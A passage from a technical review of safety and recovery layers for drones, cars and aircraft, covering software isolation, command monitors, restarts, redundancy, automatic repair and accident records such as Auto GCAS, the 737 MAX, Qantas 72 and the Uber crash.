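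Two other changes deal with components the engineer does not trust. One moves a component into its own virtual machine, as Boeing did with the camera software. The other, called attestation, checks whether a remote computer is still running trustworthy software before the vehicle accepts its messages.

Every inserted component has a contract that states precisely what it must do. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, Cofer explains that the tools either generate the component's code from a specification or take it from a library of verified parts. This makes the trusted base smaller than if an engineer wrote each filter by hand.

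*Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* lists three demonstrations of increasing size that the developers used to evaluate the method. The first used a simple drone, and the second used UxAS, a US Air Force system for planning drone missions. The third used the avionics of the CH-47, a large transport helicopter. The second and third also included challenge problems. Such demonstrations are a reasonable test of whether engineers can add the checks to an existing design and prove that they meet their contracts. They don't test whether the contracts cover what an intruder would actually send, which no proof about the filter can establish.

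A newer DARPA effort has isolated the autonomy software itself. In the PROVERS INSPECTA team's *Mission System Demo on seL4*, unmodified software for coordinating several drones ran in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission. The mission computer was real, but the aircraft were simulated. This is good evidence that existing autonomy software can work under this kind of isolation, but not that the isolation would hold.

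### Valid commands that do harm

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. They reasoned that designers should not decide in advance what a legitimate military operator may do. The aircraft therefore checked who had sent a command and whether it was well formed, but generally not whether it was a good idea. If an attacker controls the ground station or an operator turns hostile, harmful commands carry the right credentials and isolation does not stop them.

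A command monitor such as DATUM has the opposite weakness. DATUM checks each command to a drone against rules about the command's values, its order and the drone's state, but an intruder who captures the drone's networking software could bypass these checks when sending commands to the autopilot. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines DATUM with seL4. seL4 separates the networking software from the autopilot, and every command that crosses between them has to pass DATUM.

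They examine three kinds of harmful command in MAVLink, a widely used language for controlling drones with more than 300 commands:

- **Limits that are too loose.** An autopilot may check each control setting against its own limit but not check the combination. PX4 normally limits how fast a drone may pitch to 220° per second, but it accepts any limit up to 1,800°, and some combinations of permitted settings make a drone crash.
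- **Commands at the wrong moment.** The documentation for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, says that the parachute should not open while the drone is climbing. Earlier researchers found that the software did not enforce this.
- **Leftover instructions.** A drone that receives more waypoints than it was told to expect may store the extra ones and use them later. This has happened by accident: a pilot uploaded a second mission, and partway through it the drone began to follow the first.

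DATUM recognised all three when the researchers sent it the commands. The test was modest because they had written the rules with these three cases in mind. It shows that the monitor can enforce a rule, but not how many harmful commands a typical set of rules would miss.

Good rules are also hard to write. To prevent unsafe combinations, Amorim and colleagues suggest a pitch-rate limit that multiplies three other control settings, each with an adjustable weight. One of those settings is zero by default, so the formula as printed gives a limit of zero and would reject even the normal 220°. The limit also rises with the other settings, although high settings are the dangerous ones. The formula is only an illustration, but a rule like this in service would constantly intervene when it shouldn't and still miss the hazard.

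The researchers measured the cost in memory and in the delay to each message while a simulated drone flew a course of 25 waypoints.

| Design | ArduPilot: memory | ArduPilot: delay | PX4: memory | PX4: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux alone | 38.5 MB | 3.4 ms | 89.7 MB | 1.0 ms |
| With seL4 isolation | 71.2 MB | 3.8 ms | 121.1 MB | 6.7 ms |
| With isolation and DATUM | 85.3 MB | 4.1 ms | 135.1 MB | 6.9 ms |

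The command monitor adds only about 14 MB and a quarter of a millisecond with either autopilot. Isolation adds more overhead, especially with PX4, and Amorim and colleagues trace most of this to the way their virtual machines wait for each other's messages. They expect a better implementation to be faster. Even during the longest average delay, 6.9 milliseconds, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels only 14 cm.

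All these figures come from software simulation on a desktop computer with 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. Amorim and colleagues expect similar results on a real drone because it would run much of the same code. That is plausible for the monitor's decisions but less so for the delays, since a drone's computer is far slower and runs other tasks too.

The isolation also protects less than it did in HACMS. The autopilot and DATUM are on the protected side, but they still run on Linux, and the autopilot is ordinary unverified software. An error there could disable the monitor even if no one breaches seL4's isolation.

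Amorim and colleagues describe how a false intervention might happen, but they did not measure false interventions. A skilled operator about to hit something head-on might try to slow down by opening the parachute while climbing, and DATUM would block the command. Engineers can loosen the rule for expert operators, but an attacker who has taken over an expert's ground station would then have the same freedom.

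## Experiments that restart or repair control software in motion

Isolation such as seL4's can contain an intruder, but the vehicle must still restore working software, preferably without stopping. In one experiment, a small rover switched to a backup computer in under 10 milliseconds, but its main software took about 43 seconds to restart. In another project, an automatic tool took an average of 107 seconds to repair a flaw. A vehicle can coast during the switch, but something else has to drive it during the much longer restart or repair.

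### The recovery time budget

A vehicle can survive a short loss of its main software because inertia keeps it moving much as before. *YOLO* (Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a drone that keeps gliding after its engine loses power. A vehicle can also recover much of the information lost in a restart by measuring its height and speed again with its sensors. *FIRED* (2017), an earlier version of the same work, contrasts this with a server, which cannot recover missed messages unless somebody sends them again.

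Inertia does not give a fast vehicle much time. A car at 20 m/s covers 10 m during a half-second restart. To stay safe, it has to meet this condition:

detection time + restart time + re-initialisation time ≤ tolerable time

Restarted software must re-initialise before it can drive, for example by working out the car's position. A car approaching an obstacle at constant speed can continue without control until the remaining gap equals its stopping distance. If it is travelling at 20 m/s, needs 33.3 m to stop and is 43.3 m from the obstacle, it has 10 m to spare, or half a second.

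The car has less time to recover if an intruder controls it until the layer detects the problem, because accelerating uses up the spare gap faster than coasting. Losing control of the steering can leave even less time. On a bend with a radius of 200 m, a car at 20 m/s whose wheels point straight ahead is 25 cm off its path after half a second, 1 m after one second and 4 m after two.

### Restarting after a fault

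The restart design by Abdi and colleagues can detect even a crash that disables the operating system. It uses a watchdog timer, a hardware clock that restarts the computer unless the software resets the clock in time. Each safety-critical task records its finish time in memory that survives a restart. A monitoring task checks these records and resets the watchdog only if the tasks are on time. If the operating system crashes, the monitoring task stops too, and the watchdog restarts the computer.

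The computer then loads clean software from read-only memory and repeats any unfinished tasks, which can cause delays. In one of the researchers' examples, three tasks share a processor and normally meet their deadlines. Even if a restart takes no time, repeating the lost work makes one task miss its deadline. The computer therefore needs spare processing time as well as a fast restart.

Abdi and colleagues used a simulator to compare ways of scheduling the tasks. They assumed that a fault can stop a safety-critical task but not change its output, and that faults do not come in quick succession. An intruder who leaves the safety-critical tasks running on time would not trigger the watchdog.

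### Restarting on a schedule

YOLO, short for "You Only Live Once", removes hidden intruders by resetting the controller at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. Each reset clears the working memory. It also randomly changes something about the software, such as where it stores data, so an attack that worked before the reset may fail afterward.

Arroyo and colleagues tested repeated resets on a car's engine controller and a quadcopter's flight controller. Both stayed within the researchers' safety limits, with the engine controller reset every 125 milliseconds and the flight controller every second. The design needs no second computer, so engineers could add it to existing vehicles cheaply.

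The interval between resets replaces the detection time in the time budget, because an intruder who takes over just after a reset keeps control until the next one. If the intruder accelerates the braking car at 2 m/s² for one second, the gap needed to stop safely grows from 33.3 m to 61.3 m, not counting the restart. An interval that suits a quadcopter in open air may therefore be too long for a car in traffic. Shorter intervals reduce this risk but interrupt control more often. *FIRED* also describes random intervals and an adaptive version in which the observed effects on the vehicle determine when to reset.

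Frequent resets can also stop an attack before it succeeds. Arroyo and colleagues cite an attack that took at least 29 seconds on a 1.8 GHz desktop processor. They estimate that it would take over four minutes on a typical 200 MHz microcontroller, far longer than the interval between resets. This is a rough estimate based on processor speed, and they acknowledge that some flaws give an attacker control immediately. Resets then only limit how long that control lasts.

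Some data must survive a reset, and an intruder can use it to persist across resets. A quadcopter, for example, can calibrate its sensors only on the ground, so it must keep the calibration throughout the flight. The researchers suggest encrypting such data or moving it at each reset. An intruder may also alter the flash memory, which the controller cannot rewrite every second because frequent writes wear it out.

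The intruder must not be able to cancel the next restart either. Al Maruf and colleagues, who proved that scheduled restarts can preserve safety, describe a design with an external timer that the software can set only once between restarts. After each restart, a safety controller runs with all outside connections switched off. The computer sets the timer before it reconnects, so an intruder who gets in afterward cannot change it.

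*Software Rejuvenation for Safe Operation of Cyber-Physical Systems* applies the same general idea to the PX4 autopilot. It uses experiments to choose the timing and demonstrates the result on a simulated quadcopter.

### When the flaw survives the restart

The obvious objection to all these designs is that the restarted program still has the flaw the attacker used. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) raise this objection against plain restarts in *Chameleon* and add that identical backup copies share the flaw. An attacker who needs a tenth of a second to break in could control a vehicle most of the time, even if the software restarts every second.

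Diversity makes each new attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose the attacker can make one attempt after each reset, with a one in a thousand chance of success. With a reset every second, the chance of at least one success in an hour is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 97%. But the attacker would control the vehicle for only a few seconds on average, compared with most of the hour if every attempt worked. Diversity is therefore useful only if the vehicle can survive an occasional success.

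Another defense is to discard harmful input before it reaches every copy of the software. *A physics-based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS* (Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues, 2019) presents BFT++, a design that deliberately makes control software brittle, so that an attack crashes it instead of secretly taking it over. The design runs several versions of the controller at once that differ in code or memory layout. An attack that works on one version is likely to crash another, and the crash triggers recovery.

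BFT++ also has a backup controller that receives every input late. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) explains that the delayed inputs wait in a buffer. After a crash, the system empties the buffer and restores the other controllers from the backup, which has not yet processed the harmful input.

The delay must be longer than the time an attack takes to crash a controller. Al Maruf and colleagues give a worst case of two control cycles before the crash and two more to restore the controllers, so the vehicle must tolerate four disrupted cycles. At ten cycles a second, that is 0.4 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 8 m.

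The attacker can send the same input again, so the vehicle needs enough normal operation between attacks to regain its safety margin. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) notes that the design also assumes an attacker can disrupt only one input within a given period. An attack that doesn't crash the software, such as a valid command to drive somewhere dangerous, would not trigger the recovery.

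*Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) proposes both switching among several controllers and resetting them, so that the defence still works if the detector misses an attack. Its simulations supported this, but they covered a simple mathematical system and an electricity generator, not a vehicle.

### Voting and stored predictions in Apollo

A vehicle that runs several copies of its controller may not need to pause at all. Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp (2023), in *Toward resilient autonomous driving*, ran three copies of Apollo's control module. A small trusted program compared their steering, braking and throttle commands and forwarded any command that at least two copies agreed on.

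The researchers made one copy produce random commands during a two-minute simulated drive through ten busy junctions. The car stayed on a stable path, and the voter's output differed from a healthy copy's by less than 0.1%. Late commands caused the voter to skip fewer than 0.05% of votes. Voting added 2 milliseconds of delay, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 cm.

This fault was easy to outvote, because random commands from one copy are unlikely to match those from another. The three copies were identical, so an attacker could have used the same flaw to make two of them agree on a harmful command. Lucchetti and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need different versions, which are expensive to write. Their design also depends on the operating system to keep the copies apart.

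They describe how to renew the copies in turn so that an intruder cannot slowly gather a majority. With n copies, k of them renewed at a time and a renewal time of T_R, a full round must take less time than the attacker needs to compromise too many copies:

(n / k) × T_R < T_A

If each copy takes 4 seconds to renew, renewing three in turn takes 12 seconds. But if one copy is compromised while another restarts, the one remaining healthy copy is not a majority. A fourth copy would give the healthy copies a majority. The researchers did not test renewal of the control copies.

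Apollo's perception module uses too much graphics memory to copy with little overhead, so the researchers restarted it instead. The restart took 3.7 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 74 m. Apollo normally predicts the movement of nearby road users for the next eight seconds, so the resilience layer stored these predictions and used them until perception was running again.

On a quiet road, the restart did not disrupt the car's driving. In another test, perception restarted one second before the car reached a busy junction. The layer classified the scene as too unpredictable, and the car stopped until perception was working again. The researchers call this evaluation qualitative and limit the method to predictable conditions, such as straight roads with little traffic. Even in those conditions, stored predictions cannot include a pedestrian who appears after the restart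 begins.

### Restarting a rover's computer while it drives

When a restart takes far too long for inertia to carry the vehicle through it, a second computer can drive in the meantime. *Sensor Data Transplantation for Redundant Hardware Switchover in Micro Autonomous Vehicles* (Lemieux-Mack, Leach and Angstadt, 2024) describes a test of this on a small remote-controlled truck at Vanderbilt and St. Lawrence universities. The truck had two Raspberry Pi computers, each with its own sensors. The primary computer ran the mission, while the secondary monitored it and controlled a switch that determined which computer's signals reached the motors. The parts cost less than $1,000.

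The rover extends START, a framework for detecting and repairing faults in vehicle software. START simulates each mission many times beforehand to learn the normal range of speeds, positions and other readings. If the readings leave that range or the software crashes, START shuts the software down, searches for a repair and restarts the mission. In simulation, START continued the mission in over 85% of attack scenarios, but the vehicle had to stop or land during the repair. The new rover's secondary computer can keep it moving during a repair, either in a holding pattern or to a safe place.

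Restarting in motion was difficult because the autopilot, ArduPilot, is designed to estimate the vehicle's position and orientation while the vehicle stands still. It allows autonomous driving only once the uncertainty of this estimate is low enough. The secondary computer already had a good estimate, so the researchers copied it to the primary computer. They also saved the motion sensor's calibration from before the mission, because the sensor can calibrate only when the rover is stationary.

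The experiments compared copying only the estimate with copying both the estimate and its covariance, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The stationary results come from 100 trials per method and the moving results from ten.

| Data copied | Stationary: average start-up | Moving: average start-up | Moving: median start-up | Moving: successful starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 s | Cannot start | Cannot start | None |
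| Estimate and covariance | 21.5 s | 47.2 s | 29.5 s | 9 of 10 |
| Estimate only | 23.4 s | 42.9 s | 24.7 s | 10 of 10 |

The headline figure of 40 to 45% faster initialisation applies only to the stationary rover. Start-up in motion took longer on average than an ordinary start-up at rest. A few sensor glitches made the estimator reset itself, and the long delays that followed raised the averages well above the medians. An unrelated hardware fault caused the one failed start. With so few trials in motion, the difference between the two copying methods could be due to chance.

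The copied estimate is slightly out of date by the time the primary uses it. To test how much this matters, the researchers moved the stationary rover up to 6 m from where they had recorded the estimate, and in some trials also turned it by 90°. Start-up still took about 20 seconds on average.

They then tested the switch with thirteen software defects, including memory errors, an infinite loop, a mathematical error and a denial of service. The secondary computer took over every time, with no pause or visible change in speed or direction. Each transfer took less than 10 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s would travel at most 20 cm. Detecting the defect takes additional time, but the 43-second restart no longer counts against the time budget because the secondary computer is driving. The researchers did not evaluate the repair stage again because they expected the earlier results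 to hold on a real vehicle.

The design assumes that the secondary computer stays healthy. Lemieux-Mack and colleagues argue that a simpler program on a separate computer would be harder to attack, but in the switching tests the secondary also ran ArduPilot, so an attacker who could reach both computers might use the same flaw on each. The researchers also acknowledge that interference could affect both sets of motion sensors at once, and that an intruder might send false data to the monitor.

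### Repairing the flaw on board

The rover's defects closely match a list from an earlier project funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The University of Virginia's *Trusted and Resilient Mission Operation* (2019) describes tests of automatic repair in which a government-provided red team planted fourteen defects in ArduPilot and tried to exploit them during missions, first in simulation and later on a physical rover. That project had already combined monitoring, switching and repair on a real rover, although Lemieux-Mack and colleagues describe theirs as the first hardware version of START. They added the ability to restart the software while the rover moved.

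The earlier rover also had two computers. When the trusted one detected a problem, it took over, drove the rover to a safe place and searched for a repair there. The repair tool, Darjeeling, recreated the attack in an isolated simulation to find the faulty code. It then tried small changes, often using code from elsewhere in the program, and kept any change that stopped the attack and still passed a set of test missions.

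Trying every possible change would have taken too long, so the researchers cut the candidates from about 44,000 to 3,000, partly by ignoring code that never ran. In eight scenarios, Darjeeling took 35 to 297 seconds to find its first acceptable repair, averaging 107 seconds. A car at 20 m/s would travel more than 2 km in 107 seconds, so repair depends on having another controller or a safe place to stop.

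Darjeeling repaired ten of the fourteen defects in simulation and every defect tested on the physical rover. According to the text of the project's report, ten of the original defects applied to the rover, but the report's table lists eleven, only five of which have numbers from the original list. The rover trial was therefore not a second test of the same fourteen defects.

The repair times are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers prepared each of the red team's defects in advance so that Darjeeling could reproduce it reliably. They acknowledge that a real attacker would not supply a flaw's source code, and say that the rover could do the same preparation after detecting an attack. The preparation would then add to the 107 seconds.

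A repair can pass every test and still damage something the tests do not cover. Darjeeling found up to 18 acceptable repairs for a single defect, and some may have removed useful functions along with the flaw. The researchers therefore grouped repairs that made the program behave similarly, which cut the number a person had to review by up to a factor of five. Grouping helps after a mission, but a moving vehicle may not be able to wait for the review.

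Besides repair, the project hardened the software before the mission, which made five of the simulated attacks harmless without stopping the program. The monitor detected every defect in both sets of tests. The project also proved that exactly one of the two computers controls the rover at any time, although this does not prove that the right one does.

### Replacing only the damaged part

A vehicle can recover faster if it replaces one damaged component instead of repairing or restarting everything. Tsai and colleagues did this on their small test car when an attack changed the files of its object-detection software. The car regularly computed a hash of these files, a short code that changes if a file changes, and compared it with a trusted value. If they differed, the car switched to a backup perception module and restored the original files.

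In the reported timeline, the car detected the change in 0.030 seconds and restored the files in another 0.002 seconds. A full-size car at 20 m/s would travel 64 cm in those 0.032 seconds. Detection would probably take longer in most cases, because the car computed the hash only every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, depending on the test. If a change can happen at any moment, the average wait for the next check is half that interval, or 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The change in the timeline happened at exactly 25.00 seconds, so a scheduled check may have followed almost immediately.

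The researchers triggered five changes under each test condition, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s, and the car detected all of them. The small sample matters little for the detection result, because a changed file almost certainly produces a different hash, but it matters more for the timing results. In a separate run at about 0.33 m/s, the car still stopped at a stop sign ten seconds after an attack changed its software.

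The method requires a clean backup and a trusted hash that the attacker cannot change. It does not close the route the attacker used to alter the files, so the attack can happen again, but it restores the files each time without a restart.

Chameleon protects vehicles against memory-corruption attacks, in which harmful input overwrites part of a program's memory and can give the attacker control. Salehi and Pattabiraman divide the autopilot software into 12 to 26 compartments, each responsible for a task such as updating the altitude. They record each compartment's inputs and outputs over more than 100 missions per vehicle and train a small neural network to imitate it. This automatically creates a replacement that differs from the original software. When a detector identifies a compromised compartment, Chameleon switches it off and uses the neural network instead.

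Replacing the software with a neural network that does the same task differently protects against a repeat attack better than a plain restart, which leaves the original flaw in place. The network receives a fixed list of numbers, not messages whose length an attacker can choose, so the original attack is unlikely to work on it. The program that runs the network could still have other flaws, and false inputs could still make its output less accurate.

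The researchers tested recovery from attacks only in simulation, running each of five missions five times. The table shows how far from their destinations the vehicles ended up.

| Response to the attack | Average distance | Range across missions |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 7.8 m | 5.1 to 9.6 m |
| Gecko: replace the compartment's output with stored default values | 48.2 m | 29.2 to 69.3 m |
| No recovery | 271 m | 26.9 to 380.3 m |

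Salehi and Pattabiraman count a mission as successful if the vehicle ends within 10 m of its destination. They justify this limit by the error of ordinary satellite receivers, but the simulator can measure the distance accurately, so the limit is generous. A car 9.6 m off would be more than two motorway lanes from where it should be. The comparison with Gecko is also incomplete, because they tested only its automatic version, and Gecko can also use replacements that engineers write by hand.

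Chameleon used an average of 8.5% of processor time on three real vehicles. Its design assumes that an existing detector catches the attack and identifies the right compartment. The time this takes would count against the budget, but the tests measured how far off course the vehicle ended up, not how long recovery took.

A false alarm would probably do little harm in open air. When the researchers replaced compartments in ten simulated missions with no attack, all the vehicles finished without crashing, on average 5.4 m from their destinations.

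## Service records and accident reports

The layer with the strongest service record pulls crewed fighter jets out of dives and, by official counts, has saved at least 11 aircraft. Airliners also carry automatic functions that can override the pilots. Some have acted on false data, with fatal results in the Boeing 737 MAX.

All these aircraft had human pilots, so their records are evidence about autonomous vehicles only by analogy. The same is true of the airliner terrain warnings disrupted by interference with satellite navigation. An autonomy engine controlled the X-62A test aircraft, Uber's test car, and the Cruise and Waymo robotaxis, so the evidence from them is more direct, but there is less of it.

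### How Auto GCAS decides to take over

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, protects pilots who have passed out, become disoriented or stopped watching the ground. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground. Earlier systems only sounded a warning. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that such systems were prone to false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot.

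Auto GCAS uses a look-ahead check with one fixed fallback manoeuvre. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works:

1. The system scans a stored terrain map around the aircraft's path and keeps the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a simple profile.
2. It simulates a recovery from the aircraft's present state: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
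3. It compares the simulated path with the profile and takes over at the last moment at which the recovery still clears the ground.

The system needs no extra sensors. It uses a single manoeuvre because engineers can verify it in advance and pilots already know it from training. Hobbs and colleagues mention experimental versions that choose among three or more manoeuvres, for small drones, cargo aircraft and less agile aircraft.

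Much of the design concerns when the system should not act. It stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the navigation system gave the wrong direction for up, the "recovery" could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot is unprotected while the system is inactive, but a healthy pilot can still fly the aircraft. An autonomous vehicle would need another fallback.

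The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. That is reasonable for a trained pilot, but an autonomy engine that an intruder might control should not be able to do either.

### Setting the limit on needless pull-ups

The designers measured the safety margin as how much longer the system could wait before acting and still just miss the ground. They used time rather than height because a height that is ample in a shallow descent may be too little in a steep dive.

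In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they felt they had to. They rated their anxiety and the timing of each pull-up. From these results, the designers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 m in that time. Errors in the navigation, the terrain map and the predicted manoeuvre all have to fit within that allowance.

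The first flight-test runs left at least 4 seconds to spare. Later runs reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, unless the crew had already reached its comfort limit. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. On the last flight, an engineer saw the aircraft kick up dust from the desert floor without triggering a needless recovery.

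Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust in the system. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more recklessly. The interviews do not give a false-intervention rate for ordinary squadrons.

A version for light aircraft shows how much depends on this tuning. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA's software in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it prevented 98.5% of the collisions. They also ran its monitor on recorded position broadcasts from 8,241 flight segments, totalling 3,377 hours. The software would have taken control 6,757 times, or about twice per flight hour, with at least one activation in about a third of the segments.

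Most of the activations the researchers examined happened near runways, often while pilots practised landing and taking off again. The software already suppressed activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways, which cut the number in one month's data from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the rest came just before the aircraft entered the rectangle, when a pull-up could itself be dangerous.

The problem is probably smaller than the recordings suggest. They contained only about one position per second and no bank angle measurements, so the researchers had to estimate the bank angle. Noise in the satellite positions sometimes made a landing aircraft appear to be beside the runway. A few activations were justified, including some during practice emergency landings. Even so, few pilots would leave a system switched on if it took over close to twice an hour.

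### Counting the saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the highest official count, up from the laboratory's earlier figure of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division repeated that figure in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

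Counts of saves depend partly on judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22. That aircraft's version of the system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin, following a separate Defense Department analysis, counted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up.

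The research laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design goal based on past accidents. Neither figure comes with a count of the emergencies the system missed in service. Even if it missed none, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 78%. The published totals also omit needless pull-ups.

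Still, the record is strong evidence that a simple layer with full control of an aircraft can save lives in real emergencies. The record includes no known attacks on the system's data.

### Machine-learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA began letting machine-learned software fly it. They kept an older protection system, proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. The Air Current reports that when the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot.

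This is close to a textbook Simplex design, with a person as the final fallback. It also gave the engineers some freedom to change the software between flights, and occasionally during them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 test missions before the first dogfights against human pilots. In those dogfights, the aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other. The software had learned to fight in simulations that did not penalise overloading the airframe, so the developers added rules against this before the flights.

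The safety pilots never had to take control in the missions before the dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base adds that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights either. Neither statement gives the number of times the safety system tripped automatically. The flights therefore show that this combination of software, limits and pilots worked safely, but not how often the limits were needed, if at all.

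The tests have since moved to other F-16s. Piloted flights and autonomy tests of the modified aircraft have begun (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes the tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person supervises the software and can intervene.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

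Boeing added the MCAS software to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles. MCAS worked like a general safety monitor, although it was not one. It used a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and compared the reading with a threshold. It could move the whole horizontal tail without a command from the pilots.

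On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a repaired sensor had been miscalibrated and that the airline had not detected this when fitting it. Soon after take-off, MCAS began pushing the nose down, moving the tail by up to 2.5° each time. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and then acted again, because the false reading had not changed. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar sequence, killing 157.

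The hand-back rule made the effects of the sensor fault much worse. MCAS behaved like an unlatched layer, with no memory of earlier activations, so a constant false reading could retrigger it indefinitely. If MCAS had been limited to one activation, the pilots would have had a much smaller error to correct.

Boeing relied on the pilots as the fallback and assumed they would recognise the problem within seconds. A US House of Representatives investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The Lion Air crew also faced several simultaneous warnings caused by the same sensor. The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

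The revised software compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by 5.5° or more with the flaps up. MCAS acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. Like Auto GCAS, MCAS now does not act when its data are doubtful, which works because the aircraft can fly safely without it.

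### Qantas flight 72

A similar failure occurred on an Airbus A330 in October 2008, even though the aircraft had three sensors. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down, throwing people and objects against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

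One of the aircraft's three air-data units had begun sending brief false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. To filter out such spikes, the flight computers checked whether a reading differed too much from the median of the three. If it did, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the current readings. This filter handled single spikes, but if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as valid.

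Two protective functions then responded to the false angle. Together they commanded 10° of nose-down movement from the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° nose-down and lost 690 feet before the pilots recovered it. A smaller dive followed a few minutes later.

The computers checked the readings against the median but normally flew the aircraft on the average of two sensors. If they had flown on the median, the spikes from one unit would have had almost no effect, because the other two sensors agreed. The redundancy was adequate, but there was an error in the timing rule for when to trust a reading again.

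The investigators knew of only one such accident in more than 28 million flight hours on this type of aircraft and the closely related A340. Ten simulators running day and night would take about 320 years to cover that many hours. Random testing would therefore almost certainly have missed the flaw, but a test that deliberately repeated spikes at different intervals could have found it quickly. Airbus changed the algorithm after the accident.

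### The A320 recall of 2025

The false data in the Qantas accident came from outside the flight computers, but an incident on 30 October 2025 pointed to data corruption inside one. A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command and diverted to Tampa, where emergency services took at least 15 people to hospital. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency described the loss of altitude as brief and limited, and said the autopilot had stayed on throughout.

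The agency named a malfunction of the elevator and aileron computer as a possible contributing factor. This computer turns pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces, so it is part of the trusted base. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Some space scientists dispute the solar explanation because radiation levels were ordinary that day, and they consider a stray cosmic ray more likely. Either cause would call for the same precaution. The agency warned that, at worst, a similar fault could move the elevator enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

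On 28 November, Airbus asked airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, which took two or three hours per aircraft to install. Several hundred others were expected to need new hardware. Airlines finished most of the work within days, although some had to cancel flights.

The fix resembles a Simplex fallback across a whole fleet, since it replaced a newer program with an older one that had a longer record. This was possible because the older version was still available and compatible with the aircraft. But the recall shows that when vehicles share a trusted component, one incident can become a problem for thousands of them at once.

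### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency-braking system, separate from Uber's driving software. Uber had set this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The National Transportation Safety Board gives two reasons why Uber disabled Volvo's braking system during automated driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Both are real engineering problems, but Uber solved them by removing the independent layer. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system active during automated driving.

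Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is the closest thing in the road record to a comparison with and without a layer, but it is a simulation by the system's manufacturer and assumed particular movements by the pedestrian.

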